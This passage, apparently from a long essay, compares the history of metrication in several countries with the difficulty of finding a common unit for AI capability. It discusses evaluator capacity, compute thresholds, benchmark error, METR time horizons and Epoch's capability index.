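In 1921 Japan's parliament made metric units the only lawful ones. The law took effect in 1924, giving public bodies ten years to comply and everyone else twenty. Primary schools began teaching metric units in 1925. Supporters made a film about a boy named Keitaro, who weighs his family's groceries and finds that the shops have been cheating them. The film played at a Tokyo exhibition that drew 30,000 visitors.

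As the first deadline approached, Okabe Nagakage, a member of the upper house, organised a campaign against compulsion. He thought the metric system represented Western materialism. An architect in his group argued that traditional buildings depended on the *shaku*, and an astronomer saw no harm in using several systems. Supporters of the metric system replied that the Japanese army had used metric units from the start. The government postponed enforcement in December 1933 and amended the law again in 1939. *The Measurement Law Enforcement Law* (Government of Japan, 1951) kept the traditional and British units lawful until 31 December 1958, and for longer for land and buildings, where they remained lawful until 1966.

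Japan's long overlap between the two systems gave people time to learn but also opponents time to organise. Indian shopkeepers had two or three years with both systems, while most Japanese businesses were promised twenty. Schooling may help explain why the later deadline held, since the pupils who first learned metric units in 1925 were about 40 by 1959.

### Brazil's broken scales

Brazil adopted the metric system in 1862 and gave people ten years to prepare. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Revolt against the weighing scale*, metric units became compulsory in 1873, and anyone who did not use them risked a fine or prison. The law required schools to teach the system, but many Brazilians had no schooling. The government still imported the standard weights from France and distributed them unevenly.

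Brazil's north-east was in an economic crisis, with drought and falling prices for sugar and cotton. The government added a tax on goods laid out on the ground at markets and a new military recruitment law. Traders also had to buy metric scales and weights. On 31 October 1874, people at a market in Fagundes, in the province of Paraíba, smashed the new scales. People called the revolt Quebra-Quilos, or "break the kilos". The thesis *Quebra-quilos and peasant resistance* counts fifty uprisings across four provinces and lists high prices, fear of enslavement and the imprisonment of two bishops among the causes.

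The historian María Verónica Secreto tells Pesquisa FAPESP that people distrusted the government because they thought it made laws for the benefit of a few. Officials blamed ignorant peasants who distrusted science for the riots, but Secreto's explanation seems better, since rioters in Campina Grande also broke into the jail and destroyed public archives. A poor farmer had little reason to believe that an official's new scale was fair when officials were also raising his taxes and might conscript his sons.

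Soldiers put down the revolt brutally, but it delayed the metric system. The government made a serious new effort only between 1930 and 1945, when industry needed common measures. General use therefore came at least 68 years after the law.

### What made the law hold

| | First law | When metric units took hold in trade | Gap | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1795 | 1840 | 45 years | Too few instruments, little schooling and distrust of converted prices |
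| India | 1956 | 1962 to 1964 | 6 to 8 years | Making and distributing 50 million weights |
| Japan | 1921 | 1959 | 38 years | Political opposition as the deadline approached |
| Brazil | 1862 | 1930s or later | At least 68 years | Scarce instruments, little schooling and distrust of the state |

These gaps are approximate because most of them end when a government enforced the law, and some people kept their old habits after that. At a market in Belém, in northern Brazil, sellers still measure shrimp and nuts by the litre and keep a digital scale nearby to show inspectors.

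India's two attempts make the most useful comparison. The country had many local systems both times, but only the second attempt came with weights, inspectors, training and money. The second attempt also came after independence and had the backing of the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Japan had inspectors and training by 1921, but its government still gave way when opponents organised. Brazil had penalties but not enough standard weights. Mexico similarly passed a metric law with fines and set up a national bureau, but people's habits did not change. The US Metric Association's *Metrication status and history* lists the need for many trained inspectors and local offices among the Mexican government's main challenges.

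These cases suggest that a decree needs enough instruments, people trained to check them, some public trust in whoever does the measuring, and a limited overlap between old and new units that gives people time to learn the new ones. Four countries are too few to show how much each condition matters. India also had radio and film to explain the change, which France and Brazil did not.

### Who would inspect AI models?

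AI regulators have only some of these things. The European Union comes closest, because it has legal duties in force and can demand access to a model. But its law does not specify a common test, so regulators cannot give evaluators the equivalent of a standard weight.

The supply of outside evaluators is also uncertain. The European Commission reports that the EU's AI Office selected 20 organisations through a public call for its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, and that experts from 19 took part. The office chose them for their experience evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and for the quality of their thinking on AI governance.

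This roughly indicates how many organisations do such work, but not how many are qualified evaluators. Some capable organisations may not have applied, and some that did may fail the independence test once the AI Office settles it. The workshop's participants suggested clarifying the proposed scoring system, including its criteria for financial and management independence.

The number of organisations is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. India's planners started from the number of shops and worked out how many inspectors they needed. Planners could estimate the need for AI evaluators in a similar way. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed testing for four risks, evaluators would have to complete 80 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took a team six weeks, the total would be 480 team-weeks, or ten teams each working 48 weeks. If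 each took twelve weeks, the work would require twenty teams.

Twenty organisations with one team each could barely handle the second case, and only if developers spread their releases evenly over the year and no evaluator had to decline work over a conflict of interest. These figures are invented, but a regulator would need real ones before setting a date. Demand is already growing, because the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and some may want the same organisations that European developers use.

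Training more AI evaluators is harder than training weights inspectors. India could train inspectors in three months because it had already written specifications for the weights and scales. Without an agreed procedure, a course for AI evaluators could teach general skills but not the test itself. That is a reason to select people by experience, as the AI Office did for its workshop, but doing so limits how fast the number of evaluators can grow.

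The EU did give European developers a year to prepare between the start of their duties and enforcement, but they had no single official test to try beside their own. Indian shopkeepers could use the overlap between old and new units to compare a kilogram and a *seer* on the same counter.

Trust may be the hardest part, because both the public and the developers have to accept the evaluator. Indian traders paid for inspection too, but each inspector covered a set area, so traders could not choose a lenient one. An AI regulator could copy this by assigning evaluators and charging developers a fixed fee. It would need enough evaluators to still have a choice after excluding those with ties to the developer.

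## Is a dual system a stage or an end state?

India let shopkeepers use old and new weights side by side for two or three years, then banned the old ones. Britain began changing to metric units in 1965 and still uses both systems in 2026. Canada started a few years later, gave up on the last part of its programme in 1985, and also uses both. All three governments originally expected the metric system to take over.

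### Britain's plan for industry

British law had allowed either the metric or the imperial system for most purposes since the 1890s. After the Second World War, an official committee chaired by E. H. Hodgson reviewed the law. Its report, often dated to 1949, came out in May 1951. The committee thought Britain's real choice was between keeping two legal systems and abolishing the imperial one. The Department of Trade and Industry's *White Paper on Metrication* (1972) quotes the committee's warning that leaving people to choose until the change became unavoidable would cause "more inconvenience than an ordered change within a specified period".

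Hodgson's committee wanted to phase out imperial units over 20 years, together with the Commonwealth and the United States, according to the UK Metric Association's *Extracts from key reports*. Ministers would not commit to this. When an MP pointed out that India had gone metric, a trade minister replied that the government was still not prepared to abolish the imperial system (Hansard, 1957).

Manufacturers changed the government's mind about metrication because more than half of British exports were going to metric countries by 1965. The government's announcement that year, printed in Hansard (1965), set a ten-year target that covered most of industry but not shops or road signs.

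The 1972 white paper was more cautious still. The government would not use its own purchasing to speed up the change, there would be no "M-day", and road signs were unlikely to change for a long time. Yet the paper also argued that keeping imperial units for shoppers while industry used metric ones would be confusing and costly. By 1980 Britain was close to that arrangement.

### Why the shops stayed behind

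The government set up a Metrication Board in 1969 to coordinate the change, but gave it no powers and did not let it campaign for the metric system. In its final report, the Metrication Board (1980) says it had warned ministers in 1974 that some retailers would hold out unless the law set a cut-off date, and that these holdouts would deter the rest from changing.

Carpet shops agreed to price by the square metre from February 1975, but in 1977 a large chain went back to the square yard. A carpet that costs £10 a square metre costs £8.36 a square yard, so the chain looked cheaper while charging the same. It drew customers, so its competitors switched back too. The gap between metric and imperial prices was even larger for food shops, since £2.20 a kilogram is about £1 a pound.

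The board negotiated programmes to convert all remaining shop sales by the end of 1981. Retailers agreed, provided the dates were legally binding. The government put draft orders before Parliament in March 1978, withdrew them in May, and asked the board to seek a voluntary agreement. The board consulted about a hundred organisations, and none would recommend one, though every part of the retail trade would accept a timetable set by law. In November 1979 a new minister, Sally Oppenheim, announced that there would be no more compulsory orders and that the board would close the following April. The board had cost £8.3 million, according to Hansard (1979).

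Packaged food went much better because its timetables did have legal force. By the start of 1980, more than 95% of basic groceries by value came in round metric sizes. In August 1979, while butter, margarine and instant coffee were all changing, the board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which only 38 were complaints about metrication. Yet a survey that month found that 46% of those who knew about the change opposed it and 31% favoured it. Even so, 84% thought they would cope when they had to.

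Petrol stations switched to litres without a legal order because it saved them money. Many pumps could not show a price above £2 a gallon, and adapting them to sell by the litre was generally cheaper than adapting them to show higher prices.

Shops in Australia and New Zealand had the same difficulty, and in both countries the dual system was a stage that ended by law. Voluntary retail programmes failed in three Australian states, and most states then banned imperial units in retail sales. New Zealand's retail federations asked the government to make metric units compulsory, and it prohibited non-metric units in shops from 30 June 1979, though most retailers had switched before then.

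### European law and the metric martyrs

Britain eventually converted its shops, but by then many people saw the change as something Europe had imposed. *Inching Towards the Meter* (Velkar, 2017) points out that the government had chosen metric units in 1965, eight years before Britain joined the European Economic Community. Opinion hardened during the high inflation of the mid-1970s. In polls between 1972 and 1975, a quarter to a third of people blamed inflation on the new decimal currency, and politicians encouraged them to suspect metric units as well. European deadlines for metric units then made it easy to present the whole policy as foreign.

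British governments negotiated several delays before ministers made the *Units of Measurement Regulations 1994* under the European Communities Act 1972, the law that gave effect to European rules in Britain. Shops had to use metric units for packaged goods from October 1995 and for most loose goods from January 2000.

Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer in Sunderland, kept selling by the pound. According to the Queen's Bench Division's judgment in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), an inspector warned him in February 2000 that his scales had to show metric units, and in March cancelled the stamps that made them legal for trade. In July an official bought 34p worth of bananas from him, and the council seized the scales. Newspapers called Thoburn and four other traders the "metric martyrs".

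Their lawyer argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985 had allowed both pounds and kilograms and, as the later law, had cancelled ministers' power under the 1972 Act to remove the pound. The court rejected this in February 2002. It held that the 1972 Act was a constitutional statute, which Parliament could repeal only by making its intention unmistakable.

Another of the traders, Colin Hunt, had bought metric scales but still priced his goods by the pound, so he had to convert every sale. An official paid him 80p for cassava priced at 40p a pound. That should have bought two pounds, or 907 grams, but the official received 742 grams. The judge saw no reason to doubt that Hunt had miscalculated.

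After the 2000 deadline, traders could still show pounds beside kilograms on price labels, at first for a limited time. The government extended this permission more than once, and in 2009 the EU and then Britain removed the end date. Metric Views' *British Exceptionalism and the Long, Strange Story of UK Metrication* (2026), a post on a pro-metric blog, blames the decision to avoid compulsion in the 1960s and 1970s for turning a transition into a lasting dual system. That fits the shops well. Road signs are different, because drivers and sign makers could not have converted them voluntarily, and the government chose to leave them unchanged.

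### Nobody wants to move

After Britain left the EU, its government could have brought the pound back as a main unit for selling goods by weight. It asked the public about this in 2022 and published the results in *Choice on units of measurement* (2023).

| Preference | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep metric as the main unit, with imperial optional | 81,867 | 81.1% |
| Metric only | 17,798 | 17.6% |
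| More freedom to use imperial | 870 | 0.9% |
| Imperial only | 403 | 0.4% |

The government decided not to change the law. These figures do not represent the whole population, because respondents chose to take part and supporters of the metric system may have been keener to reply. The questions, however, favoured imperial units. Britain's statistics regulator, in a post also called *Weights and measures*, describes complaints about a question that let people choose imperial units alone or imperial with a metric equivalent, but not metric alone.

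A 2023 YouGov survey found similar reluctance to change road signs, with 22% supporting a switch from miles to kilometres and 62% opposing it. So there seems to be little demand to restore pounds in shops or to remove miles from roads, and either change would be unpopular.

Habits are still changing, though unevenly. In a 2015 survey, 75% of people aged 18 to 24 used metric units for cooking, compared with 28% of those over 60. But 60% of the younger group did not know their weight in kilograms, four decades after schools began teaching mainly in metric. At this rate, people may switch to metric for cooking without any new law, but may take much longer to switch for body weight.

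### Canada and Hong Kong

Canada set up its Metric Commission in 1971 and planned to make everyday transactions metric by the end of 1980. By early 1980 the programme was about 55% complete. Road signs, weather reports and postal rates had changed, and 85% of petrol stations sold by the litre. As in Britain, shops asked for a law so that nobody could gain by delaying the switch. The government issued one for weighed food in May 1979, with a deadline at the end of 1981, but soon postponed it for at least a year.

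The Progressive Conservatives won the 1984 election after many of their MPs campaigned against compulsory metrication. In 1985 the new government closed the commission and relaxed the rules that required some shops to use only metric units. Canada's planners had always expected their progress to depend partly on the United States, Canada's largest trading partner. By 1985 the United States had closed its own Metric Board.

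The mixtures that resulted are different in the two countries.

| Use in 2026 | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits and road distances | Miles | Kilometres |
| Petrol | Litres | Litres |
| Loose fruit, vegetables and meat | Kilograms by law, with pounds optional | Often advertised per pound, with the metric price alongside |
| Draught beer | Pints by law | Often pints or fluid ounces |
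| People's height and weight | Often feet, inches, stones and pounds | Mostly feet, inches and pounds |

Hong Kong never set a completion date. Its Metrication Ordinance of 1976 allowed metric units to gradually replace imperial and Chinese ones in the law. Fifty years later, fresh-food markets still use Chinese or imperial units, and estate agents quote flats in square feet.

### What two systems cost

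The most regular cost falls on manufacturers, who have to stock two sets of parts and convert between drawings. In early results from the Metrication Board's survey of more than 800 British firms, this cost was nearly 3% of the value of their home sales each year. The same firms could have recovered the cost of new metric equipment in less than two years. The board favoured finishing the change, so its figures deserve some caution. But it argued, plausibly, that firms did not convert because they could not stop handling imperial parts while their customers and suppliers still used them.

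Using two systems also makes rare but serious mistakes possible. On 23 July 1983, Air Canada Flight 143 was due to fly from Montreal to Edmonton with a stop in Ottawa. The aircraft was a new Boeing 767, the first type in the airline's fleet to measure fuel in kilograms instead of pounds. It needed 22,300 kilograms of fuel for the trip. Its fuel gauges were not working, so the ground crew measured the fuel in the tanks by hand and found 7,682 litres.

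They should have multiplied by about 0.8 to convert litres to kilograms, but they used 1.77, the number of pounds in a litre of jet fuel.

| | What the crew calculated | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 13,597 kg (in fact pounds) | About 6,170 kg |
| Fuel still needed | 8,703 kg | About 16,130 kg |
| Litres to add | About 4,920 | About 20,090 |

The aircraft therefore left with about 22,300 pounds of fuel, less than half of what it needed. The crew checked again in Ottawa but made the same mistake. Both engines stopped in mid-flight, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed on a former air force runway at Gimli, Manitoba. All 69 people on board survived.

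NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in a similar way in September 1999. During its nine-month journey it fired small thrusters to control its orientation, and each firing slightly changed its path. A contractor's software on the ground reported the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, in pound-force seconds. NASA's navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by that factor. They had planned for the orbiter to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometres, too low to survive the atmosphere.

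Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) uses the orbiter to mock the government's plan for more imperial units in shops. The comparison is a stretch because neither accident involved shoppers using two systems. Both happened when technical staff passed a number from one group or system to another without checking its unit. Other safeguards failed too, including the 767's fuel gauges. The accidents are good reasons for an airline or a space agency to use one system throughout, but they are weak evidence against using two in shops and pubs.

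### When mixing does no harm

The case for a dual system is that people can keep units they like wherever nobody needs to convert them. Physics World's *A co-ordinated measurement system is one of humanity's greatest achievements* strongly supports the metric system but accepts the use of old units beside it. A British driver can buy petrol in litres, drive home in miles and order a pint without converting anything.

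Keeping old units also avoids spending money for little gain. In 2005 Britain's transport department estimated that replacing all the country's road signs over a short period would cost £565 million to £644 million. Nearly every British driver already understands miles, so the benefit to the public is unclear. Leaving the change voluntary also removes some of the resistance to it. Thoburn's customers knew what a pound of bananas was, and prosecuting him made the metric system look petty.

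Mixing units does more harm when both serve the same purpose. Carpet shops got into trouble because customers had to compare a price per square yard with a price per square metre. Hunt made his mistakes because he priced in one unit and weighed in the other. A government could reasonably keep miles on road signs and still require a single unit for carpet prices.

### Why an inch converts exactly

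Even where dual units cause trouble, anyone can undo the confusion with a calculator. The *Weights and Measures Act 1985* defines a yard as 0.9144 metres and an inch as 1/36 of a yard, so:

1 inch = 0.9144 m / 36 = 0.0254 m = 25.4 mm exactly

The metre in turn depends on the speed of light, which British law sets at 299,792,458 metres per second in its *Definitions of Units of Measurement*. An inch is therefore the distance light travels in a vacuum in about 85 trillionths of a second. Inches and millimetres both divide the same reference. A ten-foot plank is 3.048 metres long, and converting back gives exactly ten feet.

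People can still lose accuracy by rounding. On British signs for low bridges, officials round the metric and imperial heights separately, so the imperial height on a sign that shows 4.4 metres might be 14 feet 3 inches, 14 feet 6 inches or 14 feet 9 inches. But this inaccuracy comes from the rules for the signs, and an engineer who needs the exact height can use the original measurement.

Imperial and metric units did not always share a reference. Around 1950, the Commonwealth took its yard from a physical standard kept in London, while the United States defined its yard from the metre. The UK Metric Association's *Metrication timeline* notes that the British and American inches differed slightly until both countries settled on exactly 2.54 centimetres in 1959. Before that, scientists had to measure how the two inches compared. They could do this because both were units of length, and a common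 reference then removed the difference.

Two AI benchmarks, such as a test of software repair and a test of computer security, usually measure different quantities and have no common reference.

| | Repair test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 62% | 40% |
| Model Q | 62% | 70% |
| Model R | 50% | 80% |

No formula can convert repair test scores into security test scores, because it would have to turn 62% into both 40% and 70%. The ranking also changes, since Model R comes last on repairs and first on security. Converting inches to millimetres never changes which of two planks is longer. Statisticians can estimate how scores on two tests tend to relate, but an estimate for typical models may be badly wrong for a particular one.

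Having two tests is no problem if every model takes both. A country could keep a repair test and a security test permanently, just as people measure both a parcel's length and its weight. Problems arise when a developer can choose either test to meet the same requirement, as California's SB 813 might allow. A customer who suspected the carpet chain could divide its price of £8.36 a square yard by 0.836 and find that the carpet still cost £10 a square metre. But no such calculation converts one test's score into the other's, so a customer who suspects that a developer has picked the more flattering test would need someone to run the other one.

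## Does AI have anything that can serve as a unit?

Testers could compare AI models across different tests if they could express every result in one unit. The five main candidates are the amount of computing used to train a model, the share of test tasks it passes, the length of the tasks it can complete, a statistical index that combines many tests, and a scale based on how many people could do the same tasks.

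How well each would work depends on what people want to say with the number. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as a leaderboard does. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary, so 30°C is 15 degrees warmer than 15°C but not twice as hot. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero and allows statements like "twice as heavy". ISO's definition of a unit relies on ratios, so a ratio scale fits it best.

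Perrier wants researchers to work out which kind of scale they have before they calculate with the scores. The proposed theory starts by taking a comparison, such as "at least as capable as", and checking whether it follows the same rules as numbers. One rule is that if P beats Q and Q beats R, then P must beat R. Suppose three models take three tests, and one model counts as more capable than another if it does better on more of the tests. P can then beat Q on two tests, Q can beat R on two, and R can beat P on two, which breaks the rule.

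| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | P | Q | R |
| Computer security | Q | R | P |
| Mathematics | R | P | Q |

Suppose system P beats system Q on two of three tests, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. No single score for each system can represent all three results. A tester could average the test scores, but the order would then depend on how much each test counted. Perrier accepts that a single scale of capability may not exist. The paper outlines a research programme and doesn't construct one, so it is more useful for checking candidate units than for choosing one.

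### Training compute

Training compute comes closest to an ordinary unit. It is a count of arithmetic operations, so it has a true zero, and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations took exactly twice as much arithmetic as one trained with 10²⁵. For most language models, a standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer does one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the model.

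The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but less than half of the 10²⁶ in the July version of the US FRONTIER Act. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of this size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

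Regulators can use this number before anyone has agreed on a test, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But the count needs rules, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only those 50 billion gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, while counting all 1 trillion gives 1.2 × 10²⁶, above both. The lower figure is the better estimate of the arithmetic performed, but a carelessly worded law could allow either.

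The larger problem is that compute measures an input. A developer with better data or training methods can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. It can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of its capability at a fraction of the compute. Users can often get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training compute. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

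### Pass rates

Developers quote pass rates for most new models. A pass rate measures what a model does, but the meaning of a percentage point depends on which tasks are in the test. On a 100-task test, each task counts for one point, whether it is trivial or nearly impossible.

The number of tasks also determines how precise the score is. For the model that repaired 62 of 100 programs, the 95% margin of error was about 9.5 points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a 400-task test would halve it to about 4.8 points, and a 1,600-task test would halve it again to about 2.4.

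A rival model that scored 68% on a different set of 100 tasks would lead by 6 points, with a margin of about 13 on the difference. If both models took the same 100 tasks, the tester could reduce that margin by looking only at the tasks where their results differed. Suppose the rival passed 10 tasks that the first model failed, and failed 4 that the first model passed. The lead is still 6 points, but the margin falls to about 7. The rival may well be better, but the margin is still larger than the lead, so the test is too small to establish it.

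Running each task several times helps less than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated attempts, each by one model at one task. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at each of 100 tasks therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of 800 tasks.

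*Metrology for AI* (2019) compares a benchmark to a laboratory instrument, whose users should know the smallest difference it can detect. By that standard, a developer who advertises a two-point lead on a 100-task test is reporting a difference too small for the test to detect reliably.

Larger tests would reduce this error but would not make every point equal. A model that improves from 90% to 95% may have solved very hard problems, or easy ones that it used to fail because of a fault in the test. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first successes matter far more than a later rise in the success rate. Lewis concludes that benchmark scores may be good only for ranking models.

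### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports results in hours, which are easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

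To estimate a horizon with the suite it used for most of 2026, METR had a model attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fitted a curve to the passes and failures. The formula that METR (2026) gives for the probability of success is equivalent to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and, to keep the arithmetic easy, a *β* of 1.

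| Human time for the task | *t* / *h* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |

The same model therefore has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

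The size of the measure depends on whom METR times. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work quickly. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. These professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a task that takes them 8 hours counts as 8 hours of work when a model completes it, even if an employee who knows the software could do it in 2.

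The timings are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. METR's own analysis found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what they can do today.

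The choice of curve also matters. In March 2026, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A scale shouldn't give a lower value for better performance, although the same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

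Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic problem. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is a tenfold increase, and so is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, so the first increase was much easier to achieve than the second. Human time has a true zero and equal minutes, but measuring AI capability in minutes does not give it these properties.

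The uncertainty grew as models approached the limit of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is two and a half times the earlier 16-hour limit, so the result depends heavily on the added tasks and the human times METR assigned to them.

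Hours of software work also don't convert into hours of other work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

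Results inside companies may be lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam's horizons are extrapolated from another index, so the extrapolation could account for part of the gap.

Despite these problems, people use the time horizon well beyond METR. Nguyen and Fithian say METR's chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including calls by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

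### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on human times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as a single scale that combines many benchmarks so that people can compare models over time. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Its statistical model assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

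expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The remaining term, *α*, measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *C* is 3, *D* is 2 and *α* is 1, the expected score is 73%. On a harder benchmark with a *D* of 5, the same model would score about 12%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from published scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

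The scale's starting point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to both *C* and *D* gives 103 and 102, which are still 1 apart, so the expected score is still 73%. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Multiplying both numbers by 10 and dividing *α* by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Epoch fixed both when it launched the index in 2025 by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anders Celsius fixed his temperature scale in the same way, using the freezing and boiling points of water. A model that scores 150 is 20 points above one that scores 130, but it is not 15% more capable, because that percentage depends on where the scale starts.

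Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between Epoch's index and the time horizon. The index can include many more kinds of test because it doesn't require knowing how long each task takes a human, but a point on it has no everyday meaning.

At least one important threshold depends on whether those points are equal. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of overall capabilities progress, relative to the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR used Epoch's index to help judge Anthropic's progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was roughly double the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

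Suppose the best model's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next. Yearly progress seems to have doubled, but it would look steady on a scale that kept the same order and scored these models 0, 10 and 20. Epoch could reply that the first scale predicts benchmark scores better, which is a good reason to prefer it. But better prediction doesn't show that equal steps on either scale make an equal difference to research, which is what Anthropic's threshold is about.

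Epoch has also compared its index with its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the index, but when people graded the work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A customer who needed this kind of work and chose by the index would have missed a large difference. This doesn't prove the index wrong, because the tasks and graders came from one organisation, and two models can be equally capable on average while one is better at a certain kind of work.

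### Scales based on human ability

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace claims that AI has reached "human level" with a more precise comparison. They define a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population, *p*, that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten could answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred could, and level 3 if one in a thousand could. A model has separate levels for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so it might reach level 4 in knowledge but only level 2 in spatial reasoning. The levels are meant to be relative to humanity as a whole, which avoids having to decide which experts to hire.

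Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues took results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. To check the method, they gave a language model the results of one group, such as younger people, and asked it to predict the result for everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average for a set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 for TIMSS, which covers many countries.

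The TIMSS predictions also correlated only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, while the groups' own unadjusted results correlated about 0.83. On that measure, the language models made the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues expect better models to improve the estimates, but warn that errors increased with cultural distance.

They also found that the levels in the original scales were not equally far apart. Fitting a base to each kind of ability gave about 32 for handling large volumes of material and about 5 for knowledge. With those bases, about 1 person in 1,000 could answer a level 2 question on volume, compared with about 1 in 25 for knowledge. Using the fitted bases should make the scales comparable if the population estimates are right.

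The scale also has an upper limit. With a base of 10, a question that only one of the world's about 8 billion people could answer would be near level 10. If nobody could answer it, *p* would be zero and the formula would give no level. This makes the scale more useful for describing ordinary abilities than the rarest abilities of the most advanced models, which may matter most to a regulator. So far the scale is a research proposal, and regulators do not use it.

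### Measuring without a physical reference

None of the five numbers lets anyone say that one model is twice as capable as another.

| Measure | What fixes its size | What it means if the number doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Twice as much arithmetic, with an unknown effect on capability |
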